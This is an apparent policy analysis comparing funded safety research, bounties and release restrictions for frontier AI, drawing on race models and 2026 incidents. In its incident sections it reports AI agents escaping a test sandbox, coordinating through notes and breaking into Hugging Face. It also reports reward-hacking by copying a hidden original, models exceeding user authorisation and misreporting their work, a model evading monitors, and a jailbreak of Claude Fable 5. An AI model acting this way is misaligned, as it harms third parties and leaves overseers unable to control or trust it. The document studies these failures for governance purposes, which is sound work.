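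The largest gap in what bounties cover is how models behave inside the companies that develop them. Developers use new models for their own work before the public can try them, and may give them access to private code, training systems and large amounts of computing power. If such a model inserted a hidden flaw into its successor's code, bounty hunters would have no access to the systems where it happened. The company could let outsiders test the model in a realistic copy of those systems, but the model might behave differently if it recognised the copy. To find such behaviour, outsiders would need to inspect records of what the model had done in the real systems, and a company would let only people it trusted do that.

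Bounties could also become dangerous as models improve. Someone who won a prize by getting an agent to copy itself onto an outside server might cause the accident the bounty was meant to prevent. Rethink Priorities considered that level of risk possible but unlikely. It recommended that organisers review the danger every year and stop inviting the public to test a model if testing became too risky.

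## Whether funding changes how developers behave in a race

New safety methods help only if developers use them, and a developer that takes the time to do so may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this problem as a race between two companies.

The race has many rounds. In each round, every company decides whether to take safety precautions, which cost c. A company that skips them works s times as fast. The companies split a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The last column uses values from the researchers' simulations, where b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

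| Company | Rival | Company's earnings per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2 |

A company earns 1.4 more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does (2.4 instead of 1, or 2 instead of 0.6). A reward of more than 1.4 per round for taking precautions would therefore make taking them more profitable than skipping them.

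Suppose safety research makes precautions free instead. A safe company would then earn 2 against a safe rival and 1.6 against an unsafe one. Skipping precautions would raise its earnings by 0.4 in each case, to 2.4 and 2, because precautions would still slow it down and reduce its market share.

In general, a company gains c + b(s − 1)/(2(s + 1)) by skipping precautions. The first term is the money it saves, and the second is the value of the market share it wins by moving faster. If the market were ten times as large, the second term would rise from 0.4 to 4, and making precautions free would remove only a fifth of the gain from skipping them. Research therefore helps most when it makes safe development faster as well as cheaper, for example by replacing a month-long test with one that takes an hour. A grant towards the cost of the month-long test would reduce the company's expenses without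 saving any time.

A profit commitment doesn't make precautions the better choice either, because the company pays whether or not it was careful. If both companies gave away a tenth of their profits, the gain from skipping precautions would fall only from 1.4 to 1.26. Payments need to depend on conduct. If each company paid a levy of 1.5 per round and got it back for taking precautions, two safe companies would still earn 1 each, while a company that skipped precautions against a safe rival would earn 0.9. Against an unsafe rival, a company would earn 0.6 by taking precautions and 0.5 by skipping them. This levy costs careful companies nothing, but if every company is careful, it raises no money for research.

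Somebody also has to find out who took precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a version of the race in which an unsafe company may be exposed and lose its sales for that round. With the numbers above, a company earns more by taking precautions, against any rival, once the chance of exposure is above 58 percent. If research has made precautions free, that threshold falls to 17 percent. Research funding can therefore make a race much easier to police, even if it can't stop the race by itself. Bounties could also raise the chance of exposure, but only if customers learn what the testers found.

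### The final prize

The example so far leaves out two parts of the full model. The first company to finish the race wins a prize worth far more than a single round's sales, and an unsafe company risks a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. Han and colleagues' simulations use a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds. If an unsafe company has a 60 percent chance of disaster, the average earnings per round are as follows.

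| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |

Both companies would be better off if both were safe. But skipping precautions gains a company about 10 per round if its rival is safe and about 30 if its rival is unsafe. A reward would therefore have to be about 30, rather than 1.4, to make safety more profitable whatever the rival does. Making precautions free would be worth only 1 per round. If developers believe that the winner will dominate the industry, small subsidies are unlikely to change their behaviour. The smaller figures are a better guide if dominance is distant or doubtful and companies care mainly about current sales.

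With these speeds, Han and colleagues find that the companies' individual and shared interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, safe companies do well enough for others to copy them. Below it, the companies are collectively better off being unsafe, and the researchers see no need to intervene.

That last conclusion depends on the model's weakest assumption, that a disaster harms only the company that caused it. In the earlier example, the 1 percent chance of disaster is far below the 33 percent threshold, but the disaster would do $500 billion of damage to outsiders, 50 times the company's expected profit. The model is useful for comparing incentives, but governments shouldn't use it to decide which risks to ignore.

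### Rewards and penalties

Han and colleagues also let safe companies influence their rivals by giving up some of their own speed. They can speed up a safe rival by sharing staff or knowledge, or slow down an unsafe one by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. If these penalties stop an unsafe company completely, safety prevails across the whole range of 33 to 78 percent, even if the company that imposes them has to stop too.

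Rewards can also work. In one case, a company gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 units to a safe rival's. Companies that do this can displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for safe companies that don't help one another. But a company does better if it accepts help and gives none, so companies that help others remain rare. This is a good reason to pay for rewards from a levy or public fund.

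The researchers find that penalties usually reduce unsafe development more than rewards do, but very effective penalties can also suppress fast development when the risk is low. They therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high. This is sensible if low risk also means low risk to people outside the companies. Both approaches depend on companies being able to see whether their rivals took precautions in the previous round, which is hard when the work happens on a competitor's private servers.

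Cimpeanu and colleagues find that unsafe development becomes less common when a few companies compete with many others and most compete with only a few others. Regulators could then focus on those few influential companies. But nearly all frontier developers compete with one another, which is closer to the evenly connected groups where the researchers found little improvement.

### Sharing the prize

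A windfall clause could change behaviour even if none of the money went to safety research, because it makes losing the race less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models this as a race in which each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster destroys the prize for everyone.

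Companies' choices depend on how much they mind losing, which the researchers call enmity. It ranges from 0, when a rival's victory is as good as one's own, to 1, when a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

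Now suppose the companies agree that the winner will give away 68 percent of the prize, and suppose they value each donated dollar at 70 cents. They now lose much less by coming second, so the leader can choose full safety without fear that its rival will overtake it. Its expected payoff rises from 40 to 80 percent of the prize's value because it no longer risks losing everything in a disaster. More generally, Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining such a clause, and gain more when the race is more dangerous.

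These results depend on a very large pledge. Under the clause O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, a company with $5 trillion in profit would give away about 10 percent of it. In the example, a 10 percent pledge raises the level of safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. The pledge also reduces companies' incentive to race only if they value what the donations achieve.

The weakest assumption is that every competitor signs and the winner pays. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once all have signed, so that nobody loses by signing early, but this lets one holdout block it. They also find that companies seldom want to leave the agreement after they learn who is ahead. This makes withdrawal before somebody wins less of a concern, but the winner would still keep more money by breaking its promise.

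The model also assumes that a company can always reach full safety by slowing down. If nobody knows how to make a highly capable system safe, a less competitive race provides time to find out, but somebody still has to do the research.

### Cheaper computing power

Subsidies can backfire if developers use them to build more capable models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model this as a race in which companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its safety work determines its chance of avoiding a disaster that would cost every company money.

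The result depends on the safety tax, the extra cost of making a system safe. The researchers represent it by θ, which measures how quickly safety becomes harder as performance improves. If performance and safety each grow with the square root of computing power, cheaper computing power for everyone makes a disaster less likely when θ is below 1 and more likely when it is above 1.

Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a subsidy lets it double its computing power for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 8.5 percent. If θ is 2, it rises to 13.6 percent. In the second case, a tax on computing power would make development safer even before the government spent the revenue on safety research.

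A small subsidy to a single company can also make a disaster more likely, whereas a large enough one brings the risk close to zero. The company's rivals can no longer compete, so it can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize is fixed and that the company cares about performance only as a way to win. A company that also profits from reaching each new capability sooner would still have a reason to hurry. A government that provided such a large subsidy would also create a monopoly.

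Subsidising the company that fears a disaster most can increase the overall risk. Its less worried rival may respond by cutting corners, which can add more danger than the first company's extra safety work removes. Under many of the conditions the researchers tested, subsidising the less worried company was safer because it relieved the pressure on the company most likely to cut corners.

These findings come from numerical tests of selected cases rather than mathematical proofs. The more important limitation is that the model's subsidy lowers the price of computing power whatever the company uses it for. The model doesn't cover a tax credit for safety research alone, which would make safety cheaper relative to performance. But if companies could relabel capability research as safety research, such a credit would work much like the general subsidy.

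### Fines, audits and subsidies for everyday errors

Most AI companies also compete for ordinary customers, who may leave if a product often makes mistakes. Tsoy also examines regulation using the model of one provider and its client firms, all of which can reduce errors by collecting more safety data.

Suppose that doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents. If fines double what accidents cost a firm, it will use 41 percent more safety data and have 29 percent fewer accidents. A subsidy that halves the price of the data has the same effect. But fines reduce profits and may discourage firms from using AI, while a subsidy increases profits at public expense.

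The best recipient of a subsidy depends on who is already doing the safety work. If the firms are collecting their own data, subsidising them increases the total. If the provider does so much that the firms collect none, the subsidy should go to the provider.

A regulator can also audit the provider and require a minimum amount of safety work. The firms may then do less themselves, but the total doesn't fall. A minimum standard for the finished products has no effect if the firms already exceed it, and increases safety work if they don't. But standards that are too strict can drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms to stop using its model.

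Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risk. The exclusion matters more here because a firm can learn from frequent small errors and pay for the harm they cause, but it can do neither after an accident that causes $500 billion in damage.

### More safety research or slower development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares funding with restriction in a race between three developers. Gan's earlier model had only one developer and represented its rivals by a 12-month limit on delay. Both models use the same 18-month scenario, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

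If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6 percent. If a common rule limited the share that each spent on capability research, the 18 months would become 69 and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent. That limit is the best one for the developers as a group, not counting benefits or harm to anyone else.

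The difference is this large partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns to safety spending. Five times as much computing power makes safety researchers learn only 62 percent faster, while the slower pace gives them almost four times as long to learn. Funding would compare better if extra computing power sped up learning more than this.

In the model, developers race even though delay would make them all safer. At full speed, the accumulated hazard totals about 1.39, and another month would reduce it by 0.083. If developers weren't competing to be first, each would accept a month's delay for less than a tenth of that reduction. If only one developer slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan also predicts that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety controls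 and audits, won't slow the race because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

The weakest assumption is that extra time reliably produces useful safety knowledge. If researchers learned nothing and all the danger came from using powerful models, a slower pace would increase the risk by prolonging exposure to them. A rule that slows development therefore still needs productive safety research. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. The 4.1 percent figure shows how much pace can matter under these assumptions, but it isn't a forecast.

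If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, the race would slow as much as under the common rule, because nobody could get ahead by moving faster. But real developers publish late and keep some findings private. The model also covers only loss of control, so it leaves out how published findings could help criminals.

### Taxes and limits

A government that wants less of a dangerous activity can tax it or limit it. A tax sets the price and lets companies choose the amount, while a limit sets the amount regardless of cost. With perfect information, a government could get the same result from either. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) how to choose between them when the government doesn't know how much it will cost companies to cut back.

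His rule compares how quickly the cost of further restraint rises, k, with how quickly its benefit falls, m. If σ² measures the uncertainty about cost, the expected advantage of a tax over a limit is σ²(k − m)/(2k²). A tax therefore does better when k is larger than m, and a limit when m is larger. For example, Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) conclude in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models* that taxes are likely to be better than tradable quotas for some schooling fish, where the cost curve is steeper than the benefit curve.

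Suppose that each conversation with a chatbot does one cent of harm to outsiders. A one-cent tax would discourage only the conversations worth less than a cent, however popular the chatbot became, while a limit on the number of conversations might turn out much too strict or too loose. Now suppose that a model is harmless up to a certain size and catastrophic above it. A tax based on a wrong guess about demand could let a company exceed that size, but an enforced size limit would not.

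Everyday AI errors resemble the first case, and the ability to design a biological weapon may resemble the second. But the argument for a limit is weaker if nobody knows where the danger begins. If it were equally likely to begin at any of the next 100 increases in model size, each increase would have a 1 percent chance of triggering it, and a tax might work well in theory. Tests that show more precisely where dangerous abilities begin therefore strengthen the case for limits.

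A tax that accurately reflected risk could both encourage safety research and restrict release. Suppose the company in the earlier example had to pay the expected damage of $5 billion before release, in place of any later liability. The $1 billion safety programme would reduce that charge by $2.5 billion, so the company would carry it out. If the chance of the accident were 1 in 20, the charge would be $25 billion, and the company wouldn't release the model without making it much safer. Payment in advance would also prevent the company from escaping most of the cost through bankruptcy. But the government would have to know the risk of each model, and a flat charge of $5 billion for every model would give the company no reason to reduce that risk.

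Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes on expected harm fall short because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Suppose the company could afford to pay for all the damage afterwards but thought the chance of an accident was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. It would expect the safety programme to save it only $250 million and would refuse to pay for it. They propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use any trial results to decide whether to release or withdraw the model. In their analysis this achieves the best outcome for society, although in practice a trial may miss rare dangers.

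The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. One advantage is that courts can judge a harm after it happens, when they know more about it. Liability works for ordinary errors that victims can trace to a solvent company, but not for an accident that would bankrupt the company.

Climate policy offers another argument for taxes, but it is a poor guide to open weights. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer study harms that accumulate over time and find that, for greenhouse gases, a price-based policy produces several times the expected net benefit of a limit on quantity. A single year's emissions add little to the total in the atmosphere, so it matters less if a tax allows slightly too much in one year. Published model weights also accumulate, but a single release could give attackers everything they need.

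The best policy may also differ between uses of the same technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that spreads through many sectors while society learns how dangerous it is. They find that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up over time. If the technology's potential damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

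They also find that treating every sector alike helps but generally isn't enough. Suppose a drug company gains $10 each time it uses a model but exposes outsiders to $20 of expected harm, while a shop gains $3 from each use in customer service and causes $1 of harm. A tax between $3 and $10 per use would stop only the shop. A higher tax would stop both and a lower one would stop neither, so no single rate would stop only the drug company.

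Acemoglu and Lensman show that separate taxes for each sector can solve this problem. If a government can't set them, it may do better to ban the technology temporarily in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. General-purpose AI fits their description well, since the same model can serve both the shop and the drug company, and people are still learning about its dangers. A developer that hosts its own model can try to identify each customer's use, then charge for it or refuse it. Once the weights are public, people can run the model privately, which makes taxes and bans on particular uses harder to enforce.

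## How the three approaches fare against the releases and incidents of 2026

For several events of 2026, we can ask whether safety research, a bounty or a release restriction would have prevented the harm or revealed the problem sooner. The test is rough, because the answers involve some guesswork and most of the evidence comes from the companies that built the models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

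In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability to attack software, so it switched off some of its usual safeguards. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They were searching for solutions to their test tasks, some of which were impossible, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find them. By 13 July they had run code in 41 places on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

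A limit on public release would not have stopped this attack. The model responsible for most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated (Fortune, 2026). A rule about how companies test models internally could have helped, because OpenAI had reasons to stop the tests weeks earlier.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by leaving notes for one another there | A team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
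| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Took it offline and blocked the flaws it had found |
| 7–9 July | Escaped again through a different flaw | Restarted the cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated new alerts and connected its agents to the break-in |

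Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signals and failed to act on others. The company acknowledges that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' notes in early July.

More research money might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI already had tools that could have caught it. After the incident, the company ran its auto-review system, an AI that checks what agents are doing, on records of the attack, and the system flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these checks with hindsight, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. But if the results are right, the company mainly needed to use its existing monitoring during the tests. The monitor could have raised an alarm without blocking the model's answers, so it would not have spoiled the measurements.

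Research could have helped more at an earlier stage. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that cheating had increased during training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Training rewarded the result, which made similar cheating more likely. An inexpensive and reliable way to detect this during training would have addressed one of the causes.

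Bounty hunters couldn't have tested the prototype, because they had no access to it. Conventional bounties might have closed part of the agents' route. For example, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public data set, which anyone could have reported. But after OpenAI blocked the agents' first ways out, they found a new one within a few days, so fixing flaws one at a time would probably have delayed them at best.

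OpenAI reacted more strongly after a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September through a gap in the network settings. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's own account. OpenAI has also cut off live internet access during training and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Unlike a limit on release, these restrictions apply during development, when the danger arose. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to add another by preventing OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

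Outside testers can cause the same kind of accident. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic had limited that model to trusted partners, but this couldn't protect anyone from a test that went wrong. A law requiring government testing before release would therefore also need to require secure places to run the tests.

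### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It then offered the model widely, but reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later.

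The restriction makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used jailbreaks to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten jailbreaks and each independently had an 8.5 percent chance of working, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one worked. OpenAI has further filters and can investigate suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower. A bounty suits this problem because outsiders can attack all the safeguards together and show which combinations fail.

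Vetting does less to prevent harm that the model causes without a malicious user. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack tampers with software that other programs rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

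OpenAI's own test had given the opposite result. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Both results can be true because the situations were different. OpenAI had built its test around the Hugging Face incident, and a model can improve on a known failure while getting worse in ways the test doesn't cover.

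Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a broader comparison, in which OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks from its own engineers. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That is an improvement, but at one flag in every 1,600 tasks, a million similar tasks would still produce more than 600 flags. In one case, Astra took a credential and used it to read private messages.

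These failures matter most among vetted users, who get the most powerful functions and the fewest filters. Vetting can exclude criminals, but an honest security engineer could still start an agent that attacks someone else's software. In this case publicly funded research found the danger. The institute's report appeared 25 days after the release began, so many customers had to decide whether to use Astra before they could read it.

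Safety research can also lose its value as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relies partly on that reasoning to detect misbehaviour, so researchers will need other methods even if the current ones work.

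The restriction did give defenders a head start. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Curl used to pay a similar amount in rewards for each confirmed vulnerability. Developers with such a model may soon need bounties more for failures of the model itself than for conventional flaws.

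### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become better at completing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI struggles to balance this ability with staying within users' limits, because an agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful but also more likely to ignore a limit.

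OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is the best example of a voluntary restriction working. No law required it, and the company gave up a product that customers might have paid for. The decision depended on earlier research into how to test models for honesty and obedience to limits. A public bounty would have come too late because outsiders never had the model.

However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only 50 days after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch as part of a heated contest with Anthropic. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Its resistance to jailbreaks had also fallen at first, so OpenAI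 adjusted its refusals.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because the model reported its work inaccurately, then released GPT-6.2 with a related weakness. GPT-6.2 may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't test GPT-6.1 to compare them, so they can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good scores less reassuring.

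### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Anthropic attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's security team had reported the problem to the White House, according to InfoQ (2026).

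Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the suspension gave very little protection, because an attacker could have used a different model. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but outsiders could repeat the tests fairly easily because most of the models were commercially available.

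The order quickly led Anthropic to train a new filter, which by 30 June blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. But every customer lost access to the model for 18 days, and harmless programming requests were refused more often afterwards. A temporary block on the disputed function would have been more proportionate.

A bounty might have prevented some of this. Anthropic opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 only when it brought the model back. But Amazon could contact Anthropic without one, so the missing channel probably wasn't the main problem. The larger gap was the lack of an agreed way for Anthropic and the government to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Research on that question would have helped them both. The draft severity scale described earlier would probably have rated this jailbreak low.

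### How long a restriction protects people

Restricting one company's model, even when justified, helps only until attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best models with open weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. By that estimate, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra might become available for anyone to download in early January 2027. The estimate is an average for general ability, and open models could take more or less time to match a particular dangerous skill.

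Developers' own cheaper models also catch up quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports on a test in which models tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model that OpenAI launched eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 50.5 percent. It costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra.

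Four months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair vulnerable systems. Suppose a new model would let attackers do $300 million of damage a month until the repairs were finished, and the repairs take six months. If everyone gets the model at once, the damage comes to $1.8 billion. If defenders get it four months before attackers do, attackers have only two months and the damage falls to $600 million. If the developer withholds the model from defenders too, attackers still have six months, and the restriction only postpones the $1.8 billion of damage.

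The terms on which defenders get access therefore matter a great deal. If vetting delayed the defenders by three months in this example, the damage would be $1.5 billion, and the restriction would have achieved little. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that OpenAI's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI admits that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work.

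Some dangers can't be fixed with anything like a software update. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, four months might not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, so a restriction would have to cover open models or last much longer. Limiting access may slow open developers down a little, because it keeps them from training their own models on the answers of a more capable one. CNA reports that some groups try to copy OpenAI's models this way, which is called distillation.

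### What experts prefer

Surveys can compare the measures more directly, but they record what experts think will work and can't show what does. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AI with general, human-like abilities should do. On average, they agreed with every statement.

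The statements covered all three approaches: bounties for reports of unexpected behaviour and dangerous capabilities, a significant share of staff working on safety, and withholding powerful models' weights unless companies could show that publishing them was safe. Measures around release had the strongest support, with about 98 percent agreeing that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, allow outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and employ red teams. But respondents could support every measure without choosing between them, so the survey doesn't show which one a government should choose if it can adopt only one.

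*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) came closer to making experts choose between measures. It asked 76 experts to judge how effective and feasible 27 measures would be against four kinds of large-scale risk, and to pick the combination they preferred. Three measures won more than 60 percent agreement for every kind of risk, and more than 40 percent of experts included them in their combinations: pre-release third-party audits, pre-release risk assessments, and reporting safety incidents along with sharing security information.

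Neither survey used a random sample, and people who work on audits may well overrate them. Both surveys took place before the incidents of 2026. An audit that began just before release would have missed the July break-in, but the preference for incident reporting looks wise given the warnings that OpenAI overlooked.

### The approaches side by side

The break-in and the shelved model show that limits on public release are very different from limits on what a company does internally, so the table lists the two separately.

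| | Funded research | Safety bounty | Limit on public release | Limit on training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Months or years ahead, if developers adopt the results | Once testers get access, usually shortly before or after release | Between training and wide use | While a company builds and tests a model |
| Dangers it reaches | Any that researchers can study | Flaws that outsiders can trigger and demonstrate | Mainly misuse by the public | Accidents inside the company, as well as later misuse |
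| Who pays | Developers, donors or taxpayers | The developer pays for valid reports, and testers bear the cost of failed searches | The developer loses sales, and users lose access | The developer loses time to rivals, and users wait longer |
| What it needs to know | Which problems matter, and whether a method works | Which flaws deserve payment, and how severe they are | How dangerous the model is, and what attackers can already get | What is happening on private servers |
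| How it fails | Developers don't use the method, or new models outgrow it | Skilled people stay away, or nobody can fix the flaw | Open models catch up, weights leak, or trusted users cause harm | Staff dismiss the warnings, or a rival carries on |

Many of these weaknesses arise because one approach lacks something another could supply. Restricting release requires evidence about particular models, and bounties can provide some of it. Research funding can pay for independent checks, but only a rule can make a company act on the results.

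### A bounty as a condition of release

A regulator could allow a developer to release a highly capable model only after outsiders had spent a set number of hours trying to break its safeguards. The developer would have to fix any severe flaw and repeat the test on the new version. It could no longer pay for a report and keep selling the flawed model.

The number of testing hours should depend on how strong the safeguards need to be. Suppose skilled testers take an average of 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. They would then have only a 5 percent chance of finding none in 300 hours, so a model they failed to break in that time would probably take at least 100 hours to break on average. To show that the average is at least 1,000 hours, they would need to test for 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak. This is achievable, since Anthropic's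 first private bounty involved more than 3,000 hours of testing. The calculation assumes that the testers are as skilled as the attackers, so the regulator would have to set rewards high enough to attract such people.

Someone other than the developer should run the test. Contests that test several companies' models already exist, including one that Gray Swan relaunched in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A regulator could charge the developer a fee in advance and use it to pay a similar organiser. The organiser should keep any unspent prize money for the next model, because a developer that got the money back would benefit from weak testers.

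The rule would also need an agreed severity scale, or a trivial jailbreak could block a useful model. With such a scale, this arrangement would have suited the Fable 5 case well. Amazon's researchers might have found their method before the launch, and an independent judge could have compared it with what weaker models do. The arrangement would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in. It could catch some problems like those in GPT-6.1 Astra, but only if it also rewarded testers for showing that an agent had exceeded its instructions or misreported its work when nobody was attacking it.

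### A levy that pays for independent audits

Auditors can work inside a company and read its records, so they can look for dangers that bounty hunters can't see. OpenAI started a trial of this kind of auditing in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine the behaviour, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The trial has rules on secure access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI set it up voluntarily and could end it.

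A levy would remove that choice. If the levy were 0.1 percent of revenue, Anthropic would pay about $67 million a year at its third-quarter rate. That would fund more than 130 auditors at $500,000 each a year, including equipment and support. A public body would collect the money and assign the auditors, so a developer couldn't replace a strict auditor with a more agreeable one. The public body should also guarantee a minimum budget, so that the auditors' jobs wouldn't depend on the industry's growth.

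In the Hugging Face case, the agents first escaped to the internet six weeks before the activity that led to the break-in began. Several OpenAI employees saw part of the problem in that time. An auditor with access to all the incident records, and no deadline for finishing the tests, would have been more likely to connect the parts. Auditors could also have compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 and reported whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to both.

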